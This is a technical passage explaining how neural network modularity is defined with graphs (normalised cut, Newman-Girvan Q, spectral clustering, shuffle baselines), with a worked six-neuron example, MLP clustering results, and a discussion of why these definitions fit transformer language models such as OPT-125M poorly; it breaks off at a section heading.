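# Graph definitions of modularity in neural networks, and why they do not carry over from MLPs to transformer language models

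## What a module is and how the two kinds of network compute

A neural network is modular to the extent that it splits into parts that people can describe and study largely apart from the rest. Most attempts to define this precisely use graph theory. Researchers draw the network as a graph, with neurons as points and learned weights as lines between them, and look for groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. They developed these definitions for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Today's language models are transformers, which contain MLPs but also have a shared vector that every component adds to, and attention, which moves information from one word to another.

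In March 2023 Nicky Pochinkov was trying to remove the ability to write code from language models while leaving their other abilities in place. Pochinkov noted that definitions based on graph structure existed for MLPs but wrote, without giving an argument, that "this ontology does not naturally continue to LLMs" (large language models). A 2022 post, *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, had already reported that the graph measures do not generalise well beyond MLPs. Both texts then look for modules in other ways. If the claim is right, the findings on MLPs are poor evidence about the models people now use, though a comparable definition for transformers may still be worth building if the claim is only partly right.

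Researchers want modules for practical reasons. Filan, Casper and colleagues give the usual one in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which is that an analyst can inspect what each module does and then combine the pieces into an understanding of the whole system. That paper's predecessor, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the one Pochinkov cited, also quotes a dictionary sense of "modular" in which each part fulfils a specified function and can be replaced by a similar one. Pochinkov had a more ambitious hope for replacement, imagining a module that holds a system's goal, which an engineer could swap for a better goal. Removing modules falls between understanding and replacing them in ambition, and *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* proposes testing it by removing everything except the part that writes code, prompting the model with Shakespeare,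 and checking whether it produces code.

The architecture does not supply such parts. Neurons in the same layer of an MLP have no direct connections to one another, so a layer is not a densely connected group, even though an engineer can configure each layer separately. Single neurons and single attention heads are also poor candidates, because both often respond to several kinds of thing at once, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They describe the problem as finding where to carve a network "at its joints". The graph definitions are one proposal for how to do this.

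### The MLP and its graph

An MLP turns an input vector into an output vector one layer at a time. If $h^{(l-1)}$ is the list of outputs of layer $l-1$, then layer $l$ computes

$$h^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right).$$

The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, one for each pair of neurons in the two layers. The vector $b^{(l)}$ holds the biases, constants that shift each neuron's sum up or down. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

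This equation translates almost directly into a graph. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, and in a weighted graph each edge has a number for its strength. Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node, including the inputs and outputs, and join two neurons by an edge if they are in adjacent layers. The strength of the edge is the absolute value of the weight between them. They record these strengths in a table $A$, called the adjacency matrix, where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is no edge. The graph leaves out the biases, the signs of the weights, and the nonlinearity.

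Their MLPs for small images take 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 inputs, and have four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. That makes 1,818 nodes and just under 400,000 edges. The researchers then prune the network by setting the weakest weights to zero until a tenth of all the weights remain, and leave out any neuron that has lost all its connections.

The degree of a node is the total strength of its edges:

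$$d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}.$$

A neuron with incoming weights of 0.5 and −2 and a single outgoing weight of 1 has degree 3.5, the sum of the weights' absolute values. A partition assigns every node to exactly one group. On the graph definition, a module is one group in a good partition, and there are two main measures of how good a partition is. The normalised cut (n-cut) is based on the share of edge strength that leaves each group, and the Q score compares the edge strength inside groups with what random wiring would give.

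Signals in an MLP run only from input to output, so the graph should be directed. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) observes that most researchers ignore the direction, for simplicity and because undirected graphs are easier to handle. It adds that nobody knows in advance how many groups to look for or how large they should be. Filan and colleagues stress that the definition refers only to the learned weights, so an analyst can apply it without choosing any inputs or running the network.

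### One transformer block

OPT-125M is a convenient running example of a transformer. It is the smallest of a family of language models that Zhang, Roller and colleagues trained at Meta and released openly, described in *OPT* (2022). It is also one of the models that the 2022 post examined for modules. Most of its dimensions come from *OPT*, but the head width and the number of neurons in an MLP block come from a table in *μ-MoE* (2025), a paper on pruning language models while they run.

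| Feature of OPT-125M | Size |
|---|---|
| Transformer blocks | 12 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 |
| Attention heads | 12 per block, 144 in all |
| Width of a head | 64 |
| Neurons in an MLP block | 3,072 per block, 36,864 in all |
| Text length in training | 2,048 tokens |

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, OPT-125M looks up a vector of 768 numbers, the embedding, which also encodes the token's position in the text. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. Each of the 12 transformer blocks then contains two smaller blocks, an attention block and an MLP block, and each of those computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, transformer block $l$ does this:

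$$x'_l = x_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_{l-1}), \qquad x_l = x'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x'_l).$$

Substituting each line into the next gives the stream after all 12 blocks:

$$x_{12} = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{12}\left[\mathrm{Attn}_l(x_{l-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x'_l)\right].$$

The final stream is therefore a sum of 25 terms, the embedding plus 24 block outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between the blocks. One more matrix then converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

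The equations leave out normalisation. Before each attention block and each MLP block, OPT-125M shifts and rescales a copy of the stream vector so that its 768 entries have a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. Barez and colleagues and Elhage and colleagues omit this step from their notation because most of it can merge into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division by the spread cannot, because the spread depends on the vector being normalised and so changes from token to token.

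An attention head moves information between positions. It has four learned matrices, which bear the names query, key, value and output. For position $i$ in the text, the head adds this vector to the stream:

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{64}}\right).$$

The right-hand formula produces the attention pattern. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ each compress a stream vector from 768 numbers to 64, and the product of the two resulting vectors scores how well position $j$ matches position $i$. The softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights that sum to one. The left-hand formula uses those weights to average $W_O W_V x_j$ over the present and earlier positions, a form that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*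 (2024) also uses. The value matrix $W_V$ reduces the vector at position $j$ to 64 numbers, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands the result back to 768.

Suppose that in the phrase "the keys to the cabinet" a head gives "keys" a weight of 0.9 when it computes its output at "cabinet". The head then adds to the stream at "cabinet" 0.9 times the mapped vector for "keys", plus a small mixture of the mapped vectors for the other words. In another sentence, the same four matrices would produce a different pattern of weights. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that this pattern, which determines where information comes from, is separable from the value-output map, which determines what the head copies and how it writes it. They also show that the 12 heads of a block work independently and their outputs add up.

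The MLP block is the familiar part. It applies

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

to the stream vector at each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. This is a small MLP with one hidden layer: 768 numbers in, 3,072 neurons with ReLU, 768 numbers out. It never moves anything between positions. The MLP blocks of OPT-125M hold about 57 million weights and the attention blocks about 28 million, and most of the remaining 40 million or so sit in the table of embeddings.

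Newer models differ from this pattern in some details. Barez and colleagues mention Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In Llama 3, heads share some of their matrices and the MLP blocks have an extra gate. DeepSeek-V3 spreads its MLP blocks over many separate "experts". Both models still add the output of each block to a common stream, so OPT-125M remains a fair example of the basic layout.

### Structural and functional modularity

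The graph definition finds structural modules, which are defined by the network's connections. Functional modularity means that different parts carry out different tasks when the network runs on data. Someone who wants to remove the ability to write code cares about functional modules, and these may not match the structural ones. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, point out that structural modularity is easy to measure once there is a graph, for instance with Q, but that functional modularity has no agreed measure.

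Béna and Goodman also built a network with two densely connected halves of 100 neurons each. Each half receives its own image of a handwritten digit, and the network must return one of the two digits, depending on whether they have the same parity. The halves can solve the task by exchanging a single bit, so each can specialise in its own digit. They varied the number of connections between the halves and used three measures to check for specialisation after training.

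In this set-up Q can reach at most 0.5. At a Q of 0.35, where about 18% of the possible cross-connections exist by the paper's formula, the networks showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only above 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the cross-connections left. These are tiny networks on one artificial task, and the thresholds may well differ for other networks or tasks. But the result shows that moderately modular wiring does not guarantee specialised parts.

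The better recent evidence for modularity in large language models is functional. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different correct answers. For every MLP neuron, they estimated how far the model's preference between the answers would shift if that neuron took its activation from the other problem in the pair. The top 0.1% of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When they replaced the activations of one task's top neurons, accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks in the same domain, compared with 2.5% on tasks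 in other domains.

Han and colleagues sort neurons by what they contribute to a task, without considering how they connect to each other, and do not count attention heads. Their result is good evidence that language models contain some division of labour, but it neither supports nor contradicts Pochinkov's claim, which concerns definitions based on a network's connections.

### Two choices behind a graph

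An ontology here is a choice of parts and connections. For the MLP, the parts are neurons and the connections are absolute weights. A trained MLP is a list of matrices and biases, and researchers choose how to represent it as a graph. Filan and colleagues adapted the MLP method to convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. They treated each channel, the output of one filter over the entire image, as a node, and measured the edge between two channels by summing the absolute weights that lead from one to the other.

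A transformer can be represented as a graph in more ways than an MLP can. The nodes of OPT-125M could be its 36,864 MLP neurons, its 144 heads, the 768 coordinates of its residual stream, or some mixture of these. Each node could appear once for the whole model or once for every token position. Nodes also need not be units of the architecture. Barez and colleagues define a circuit, the usual object of study in this field, as a graph whose nodes may be components such as heads, or "features", which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept. The edges of a circuit represent the flow of information in a particular computation. An edge could also be a learned weight, a product of several weight matrices, or the measured effect of one part on another over a body of text.

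The word "naturally" is therefore essential to Pochinkov's sentence. A transformer can be drawn as a graph, and several groups have done so. Pochinkov's claim is that the rule that gives an MLP its graph does not determine one for a transformer, so anyone who draws one must justify its parts and connections on other grounds.

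## How an MLP is turned into a graph and scored

Judging an MLP's modularity from its weight graph requires a score for any given grouping of the neurons, a way to find a good grouping, and an estimate of what the score would be if the weights had no structure. Filan and colleagues developed a procedure that provides all three, and a reader can follow most of it by hand on a network of six neurons.

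### From weights to edges

Suppose an MLP has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. One neuron in each layer belongs to track A ($a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ from input to output) and the other to track B ($b_1$, $b_2$, $b_3$). Every weight within a track is 1 and every weight between the tracks is 0.1. The graph has eight edges, four of strength 1 and four of strength 0.1, with a total strength of 4.4.

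The edges have no direction, so the weight from $a_1$ to $a_2$ counts equally towards the degree of both neurons. The inputs and outputs each have a degree of 1.1, while the hidden neurons, which have edges on both sides, each have a degree of 2.2. If the weight from $a_1$ to $a_2$ were −1, or if $a_2$ had a bias so low that it never became active, the graph would be the same, which is one of the main objections to the method.

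In a convolutional network, the weight of the edge between two channels is the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of a grid of weights, often 3 by 3. Filan and colleagues also tried the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and got similar results. Their graph leaves out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

Many convolutional networks also use batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's output using running estimates of its mean and standard deviation, then multiplies it by a learned factor $\gamma$. This changes how strongly the channel responds to its inputs, so the researchers divide the weights by the running standard deviation and multiply them by $\gamma$ before computing the edges.

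### The normalised cut

Two more quantities are needed for the score. The volume of a group of neurons $X$ is the sum of their degrees, and the weight between two groups $X$ and $Y$ is the total strength of the edges that join them:

$$\operatorname{vol}(X) = \sum_{i \in X} d_i, \qquad W(X,Y) = \sum_{i \in X,\, j \in Y} A_{ij}.$$

If a partition divides the network into $k$ clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$, and $\bar{X}_i$ stands for all the neurons outside $X_i$, the normalised cut is

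$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}.$$

In the small network, track A has a volume of 1.1 + 2.2 + 1.1 = 4.4. Four edges of strength 0.1 connect it to track B, so it contributes 0.4/4.4 to the sum. Track B contributes the same amount, so the n-cut is 2 × 0.4/4.4, or about 0.18.

The n-cut divided by $k$ is the probability that a randomly chosen edge leads out of its cluster, if the edge is chosen as follows. Each edge has two ends, one at each neuron it connects, and both ends have the edge's full strength. We pick one of the $k$ clusters at random, then pick one of the edge ends at its neurons with probability proportional to its strength. For the two tracks, the probability that this edge leads out of the cluster is 0.09, or 1 in 11.

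The same reasoning gives the score of a random partition. If a cluster has a share $s$ of the total volume, a stub from it has a chance of roughly $s$ of leading back into the cluster and $1-s$ of leading out. The shares of all $k$ clusters add up to 1, so the terms $1-s$ add up to $k-1$. Filan and colleagues use 12 clusters, so a random partition scores about 11. In the small network, if all eight weights were equal, the two tracks would score exactly 1.

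| Partition of the six-neuron network | n-cut | Chance that a stub leads out | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two tracks | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| The two tracks with their hidden neurons swapped | 1.82 | 0.91 | −0.41 |
| Inputs and hidden neurons against outputs | 1.33 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Hidden neurons against inputs and outputs | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

Swapping the hidden neurons puts all four strong edges between clusters and only weak edges within them. Grouping the hidden neurons together gives the worst possible score, because every edge then runs between clusters. The last column of the table shows Newman and Girvan's measure, which usually ranks partitions similarly.

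*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* points out that multiplying every weight in the network by the same number leaves the n-cut unchanged. A fall in n-cut during training therefore cannot come only from a uniform change in the size of the weights. The paper also notes that its formula differs from the standard definition by a factor of 2. The 2021 paper uses the same formula, so comparing either paper's scores with results from elsewhere requires checking which definition those results use.

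The n-cut is also informative only if the clusters are reasonably balanced. A tiny group of neurons with almost no edges to the rest adds almost nothing to the sum. If 11 of the 12 clusters are such groups and the last one holds everything else, the total is close to zero even though the bulk of the network has not been divided. Filan and colleagues occasionally got near-zero scores for networks trained under L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, because they thought the near-zero scores did not reflect the main part of the network. This is reasonable, but it means that which scores count depends partly on the researchers' judgement.

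### Finding a good partition

The n-cut scores a given partition, but the definition of a module requires a good one. There are about $10^{1953}$ ways to divide 1,818 neurons into 12 clusters, and finding the one with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Spectral clustering uses linear algebra to solve an easier problem instead.

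The method starts by writing a cluster $X$ as a vector $u$ with one entry per neuron, 1 for neurons in the cluster and 0 for all others. Let $D$ be the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let $L = D - A$, which mathematicians call the graph Laplacian. Then

$$u^\top L u = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(u_i - u_j)^2 = W(X,\bar{X}), \qquad u^\top D u = \operatorname{vol}(X).$$

An edge adds to $u^\top L u$ only if one end is inside the cluster and the other is outside, because only then do its two ends have different entries in $u$. Each term of the n-cut is therefore $u^\top L u$ divided by $u^\top D u$.

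The search is hard because every entry has to be 0 or 1. Spectral clustering drops this requirement and allows any real numbers. It keeps a condition that the $k$ vectors be at right angles to each other once the neurons are weighted by degree, which prevents all of them from describing the same cluster. The best vectors are then the $k$ solutions of

$$L u = \lambda D u$$

with the smallest values of $\lambda$. Because this problem allows everything that the original one allowed and more, the sum of those $k$ values can never exceed the n-cut of any real partition.

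The entries of the $k$ solution vectors can be any numbers, so the algorithm needs another step to turn them into clusters. It treats each neuron's entries in these vectors as the coordinates of a point in $k$-dimensional space. It then runs k-means, a standard method that divides points into groups around $k$ centres, and returns those groups as the clusters.

For the six-neuron network with $k=2$, the first solution has $\lambda = 0$ and the same entry for every neuron. The second has $\lambda \approx 0.18$, with an entry of 1 for each neuron in track A and −1 for each in track B. These coordinates place all of track A's neurons at one point and all of track B's at another, so k-means recovers the two tracks. The two values of $\lambda$ add up to the n-cut of the tracks, so no other division into two clusters can score lower.

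Trained networks rarely have clusters this clear. K-means starts from random positions and can settle on a poor grouping, so the software tries ten starts by default and keeps the best. Filan and colleagues found the results less stable for large image networks and raised the number to 100. They call the n-cut of the resulting partition the network's n-cut. The true minimum may be lower, so a network can look less clusterable than it is.

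The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters, $k$. The 2020 paper used 4, partly to save computation, and the 2021 paper used 12. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated their MLP experiments with 4, 7 and 10 clusters. With 2 clusters, they found no significant clusterability on either of their two main datasets. They conjecture that any number will work if it is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

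### Comparing a network with its own shuffled weights

A score below $k-1$ does not show that training produced modules, because the algorithm searches for the best partition it can find, and in any irregular graph some partitions will score lower than a random one by chance. Untrained MLPs with four hidden layers score between 10.2 and 10.4 at 12 clusters, below the 11 of a random partition. Untrained copies of a version of VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, score between 8.45 and 8.63. An n-cut of 9 would therefore be low for the MLPs but high for the VGG-16 network.

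Pruning complicates the comparison further. It removes most of the edges and leaves the rest unevenly distributed, which makes it easier to find groups with few edges between them. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports that, at 4 clusters, untrained and unpruned networks scored between 2.3 and 2.45, while pruned networks with randomly shuffled weights scored about 2.0. The shuffling destroyed any arrangement that training had produced, so the sparsity and the spread of weight sizes account for the whole drop.

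Filan and colleagues therefore compare each trained MLP with shuffled versions of itself. They randomly reorder the entries of each layer's weight matrix, including the zeros left by pruning, so each layer keeps the same weights but which neurons they connect is random. They make 50 such networks, run the full clustering procedure on each, and compare the trained network's n-cut with the 50 results. If it is lower than all of them, the one-sided p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02. They also report a Z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the trained network's n-cut is from the average of the shuffled networks.

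For convolutional networks, the edges between channels are shuffled after the graph is built. This moves each small grid of weights as a whole, without rearranging the weights inside it.

A network is absolutely clusterable if its n-cut is low, and relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled versions. It can have either property without the other. In one experiment, a training penalty designed to promote clusterability increased absolute clusterability but decreased relative clusterability. It reduced the average n-cut of small unpruned MLPs from 10.02 to 8.93, but their shuffled versions averaged 8.14. The penalty had evidently changed the sizes of the weights so that almost any arrangement of them was easy to divide.

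The six-neuron network has the lowest n-cut that its weights allow, but it would fail the test of relative clusterability. Each layer has two weights of 1 and two of 0.1, which can be arranged in six ways, so shuffling both layers produces 36 equally likely networks. Six of these match the original's n-cut of 0.18, so in a network this small, a low n-cut is no evidence that anything arranged the weights. Four of the six consist of two parallel tracks from input to output. In the other two, both inputs connect strongly to one hidden neuron, and the other hidden neuron connects strongly to both outputs. The n-cut therefore can't always distinguish a network with two parallel tracks from one whose front half barely connects to its back half.

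The earlier paper used 320 shuffles and added a second kind, which permutes only the non-zero weights of a pruned network, so the connections stay in place and only their strengths are shuffled among them. If a network scores lower than the full shuffles but about the same as the non-zero shuffles, pruning has left a clusterable pattern of connections, and the weights' strengths don't make the network more clusterable. If it scores lower than both, the strong weights also tend to lie inside the clusters.

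### Newman and Girvan's Q

Researchers who study networks in general, from friendships to metabolism, more often use a different score. Let $m$ be the total strength of all edges, and let $W_{\text{in}}(X_i)$ be the strength of the edges inside cluster $X_i$, counting each edge once. Then

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\frac{W_{\text{in}}(X_i)}{m} - \left(\frac{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

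The first part is the fraction of edge strength that falls inside clusters. Alone, it would be highest with all neurons in a single cluster. The second part is the fraction expected if every neuron kept its degree but its edges went to random partners. In the six-neuron network, the tracks contain 4 of the 4.4 units of edge strength, or 0.91, and the expected fraction is 0.5, so $Q$ is 0.41. Putting all six neurons in one cluster gives $Q$ = 1 − 1 = 0. The modularity of a graph is the highest $Q$ that any partition achieves, and it is always at least 0 and below 1 (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025, *Modularity and random graphs*).

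If all clusters have the same volume, the two scores carry the same information:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\text{n-cut} + 1}{k}.$$

When the clusters are equal, an n-cut of $k-1$, the score of a random partition, corresponds to a $Q$ of 0. When they are unequal, the two scores can rank partitions differently. $Q$ can also be used to choose the number of clusters during the search, whereas the n-cut tends to rise with $k$ and only makes sense when $k$ is fixed in advance.

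The random wiring behind $Q$ fits an MLP poorly because it allows edges that the architecture rules out, such as those between neurons in the same layer. The baseline is still correct if each cluster takes the same share of every layer, as the two tracks do, but it is wrong for a cluster concentrated in a few layers. For example, splitting the six neurons into the first two layers and the outputs gives a $Q$ of −0.13. Half of the edge strength falls inside the first cluster however the weights are arranged, so a baseline that allowed only edges between adjacent layers would give 0. Shuffling the weights within each layer avoids this problem.

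$Q$ subtracts what chance would give for one partition, but it does not correct for searching many partitions for the highest score. *Modularity from fluctuations in random graphs and complex networks* (2004) showed that even random graphs have modularity, because chance always leaves their edges a little denser in some places than in others. The effect is strongest in sparse graphs. *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2018) found that when every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, the best $Q$ is close to 1 as long as nodes average no more than about one edge each. A pruned MLP like those Filan and colleagues trained has about 44 edges per neuron, so it is far less sparse, but its $Q$ would still need to be compared with that of random networks.

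Biologists build that comparison into the score. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, wanted to compare 117 species of bacteria whose networks differ in size, and $Q$ tends to increase with size. They used a normalised version that Kashtan had introduced earlier:

$$Q_m = \frac{Q_{\text{real}} - Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\text{max}} - Q_{\text{rand}}}.$$

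$Q_{\text{real}}$ is the network's score, and $Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average score of 100 random networks with the same degrees. $Q_{\text{max}}$ is an estimate of the highest possible score, equal to $1 - 1/M$ for a network with $M$ modules. For example, a network with four modules has a $Q_{\text{max}}$ of 0.75. If it scores 0.5 and the random networks average 0.3, then $Q_m$ is 0.2/0.45, or about 0.44. A $Q_m$ of 0 means the network is no more modular than the random networks are on average, and a $Q_m$ of 1 means it reaches the estimated maximum.

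AI safety researchers took up the measure from evolutionary biology. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) introduces a series of posts, written with Lucius Bushnaq and a third researcher who goes by Avery, on how to measure modularity and what causes it. The group adopted $Q_m$ as its working measure, for lack of a better one. It also said that papers on modern networks from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley used $Q$, but Daniel Filan replied in a comment that his papers use a different graph-theoretic measure.

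It is easy to mistake the n-cut scores in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* for values of $Q$, because the paper uses "modular" and "clusterable" more or less interchangeably and explains only in a footnote that it does not use network science's technical definition of modularity. A reader who makes this mistake will interpret the scores backwards, because a low n-cut and a high $Q$ both indicate modularity.

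Neither score determines what the edges represent. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) apply Newman and Girvan's $Q$ to graphs whose edges record how similar two neurons in the same layer are, for example how closely their activations vary together across a set of images. Their modules are groups of neurons with similar functions, and the neurons in a module need not be connected to each other. They tried several similarity measures, and those based on how neurons respond to inputs produced quite different clusters from those based on how neurons affect outputs.

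### Grouping neurons by their pattern of connections

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, kept the learned weights but changed the rule for grouping neurons. Ordinary community-detection methods assume that members of a community connect mostly to each other. Neurons in the same layer are not connected to each other, so they concluded that these methods are unsuitable for layered networks. That conclusion holds only if a community has to lie within one layer. In the six-neuron network, each of the two tracks runs through all three layers, and the n-cut identifies both.

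Watanabe and colleagues look for communities within a layer, placing two neurons in the same community if they tend to receive connections from the same neurons and send connections to the same neurons. They first treat two neurons as connected only if the absolute weight between them reaches a chosen threshold. For each layer, $A_{ik}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ in the previous layer connects to neuron $k$ in that layer, and $B_{kj}$ is 1 if neuron $k$ connects to neuron $j$ in the next layer. Both are 0 otherwise.

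The method then fits a statistical model. Community $c$ contains a fraction $\pi_c$ of the layer's neurons. A connection into the community comes from neuron $i$ with probability $\tau_{c,i}$, and a connection out of it goes to neuron $j$ with probability $\tau'_{c,j}$. Given these numbers, the probability that neuron $k$ belongs to community $c$ is

$$q_{k,c} = \frac{\pi_c \prod_i \tau_{c,i}^{A_{ik}} \prod_j \tau_{c,j}'^{\,B_{kj}}}{\sum_s \pi_s \prod_i \tau_{s,i}^{A_{ik}} \prod_j \tau_{s,j}'^{\,B_{kj}}}.$$

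The numerator is large if the neuron's actual connections are likely for a member of community $c$. The communities and the probabilities are both unknown at the start, so they are estimated with the standard expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It estimates each neuron's membership from the current probabilities, then re-estimates the probabilities from the memberships, and repeats until the estimates settle. Each neuron then joins its most probable community.

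The last step summarises the connections between communities in adjacent layers as "bundled connections". The simplest rule draws a bundle between two communities if any neuron in one is connected to any neuron in the other. A stricter rule requires the fraction of connected pairs to exceed a threshold, and two further rules keep only the densest of those bundles. The result is a small diagram of the network with communities in place of neurons.

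With a threshold of 0.5, only the four strong connections of the six-neuron network remain. The hidden neurons $a_2$ and $b_2$ have no inputs or outputs in common, so the method can separate them when it uses two communities per layer, and the tracks appear as two chains of bundles. The method of Watanabe and colleagues and the n-cut give different results for a network in which every hidden neuron connects to every input and output. The method puts all the hidden neurons in one community because they have the same pattern of connections. The n-cut gives that community the worst possible score because all its edges lead outside it. The method's communities indicate which neurons occupy similar places in the network, which is useful for simplifying it but does not imply that an analyst could study one community apart from the others.

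Filan and colleagues also point out that Watanabe's group did not compare trained networks with untrained ones or with networks that have the same weights in each layer, so the group's work does not show how much of the structure it found comes from training.

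## What clustering found in MLPs and image networks

After training, most MLPs are slightly easier to divide into clusters than copies of the same networks with their weights shuffled. The effect varies with the training data, the training method and the number of clusters.

### Pruned MLPs against their shuffles

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reported the first experiments, which used MLPs with four hidden layers and three datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). The researchers shrank the CIFAR-10 images and converted them to greyscale. They trained ten networks on each dataset, then pruned 90% of the weights, because pressure to limit connections is a plausible cause of modularity in biology. They trained ten more networks on each dataset with dropout, which randomly switches off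 neurons during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them.

The researchers divided each network into four clusters and compared its n-cut with those of 320 shuffled versions. The table also shows, in brackets, the average share of a cluster's edge weight that connects it to other clusters.

| Training data | Dropout | Networks below all 320 shuffles | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled |
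|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 (50%) | 2.04 (51%) |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 (46%) | 2.04 (51%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 (47%) | 1.99 (50%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 (43%) | 2.01 (50%) |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 (52%) | 2.00 (50%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 (46%) | 2.00 (50%) |

If a network were divided into four clusters at random, about 75% of each cluster's edge weight would go to other clusters. That share is about 60% in untrained, unpruned networks and 50% in pruned networks whose weights have been shuffled. The arrangement of the weights in trained networks lowers it by at most a further seven percentage points, and by only one point on MNIST without dropout. The researchers called the trained networks "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

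Before pruning, all ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than every one of their shuffles, and five still were after pruning. These networks classified only 42% of test images correctly, but the networks trained with dropout were no more accurate, and nine of them passed the clusterability test.

Part of the effect comes from which connections survive pruning. Shuffling only the non-zero weights of the MNIST networks with dropout gave an average score of about 1.90, roughly two-thirds of the way from the full shuffles to the trained networks. All ten Fashion-MNIST networks without dropout scored below every full shuffle, but none scored below every shuffle of its non-zero weights. In the MNIST networks without dropout, the surviving connections were on average less clusterable than chance, so the low scores there must come from the strengths of the weights.

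The researchers also checked whether gradient descent produces clusters regardless of what a network learns. They trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. After pruning, these networks had about the same n-cut as their shuffles. With only 3,000 random images, the networks without dropout could memorise the labels, and all ten had lower n-cuts than every shuffle, averaging 1.88 against 2.01. So the networks became clusterable only when they learned the labels. But random labels have no natural sub-tasks, and the networks that memorised them were as clusterable as those trained on Fashion-MNIST, so a low n-cut is poor evidence that a network has split its task into meaningful parts.

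### How far the result depends on the set-up

Filan and colleagues repeated the MLP experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 12 clusters, 50 shuffles and five networks for each training method. Every network trained with dropout or without regularisation scored below all its shuffles, both before and after pruning. In pruned MNIST networks, 74% of a cluster's edge weight connected it to other clusters, compared with 77% in the shuffles. Dropout lowered the figure for trained networks to 70%.

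Penalties on the weights gave less consistent results. An L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, produced pruned MNIST networks with an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. The shuffled score may be this low partly because shuffling cut small groups of neurons off from the rest, and sensitivity to such groups is a known weakness of the n-cut. Filan and colleagues conclude that MLPs trained on image classification are reliably more clusterable than their shuffles unless they are trained with an L1 or L2 penalty. The earlier CIFAR-10 networks without dropout are an exception.

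MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks fail the test when divided into only two clusters. MNIST networks without dropout have an average n-cut of 0.333, and their shuffles average 0.330. The algorithm is probably separating early layers from late ones in both the original networks and the shuffles. By a rough calculation, cutting the MLP between its first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34 if all the weights had the same strength. Shuffling weights within each layer cannot change the score of that cut, because the score depends only on the total weight in each layer.

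Depth seems to matter with more clusters too. When the 2020 researchers divided one Fashion-MNIST network into ten clusters, five of the clusters together held 99% of the neurons in the first hidden layer, 15% of those in the second, and none in the third or fourth. Clusters like these are stages of processing rather than parallel tracks from input to output. The CIFAR-10 results are less clear, because nine of the ten networks without dropout passed the shuffle test with two clusters, but only one passed with four.

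### Tasks designed to produce clusters

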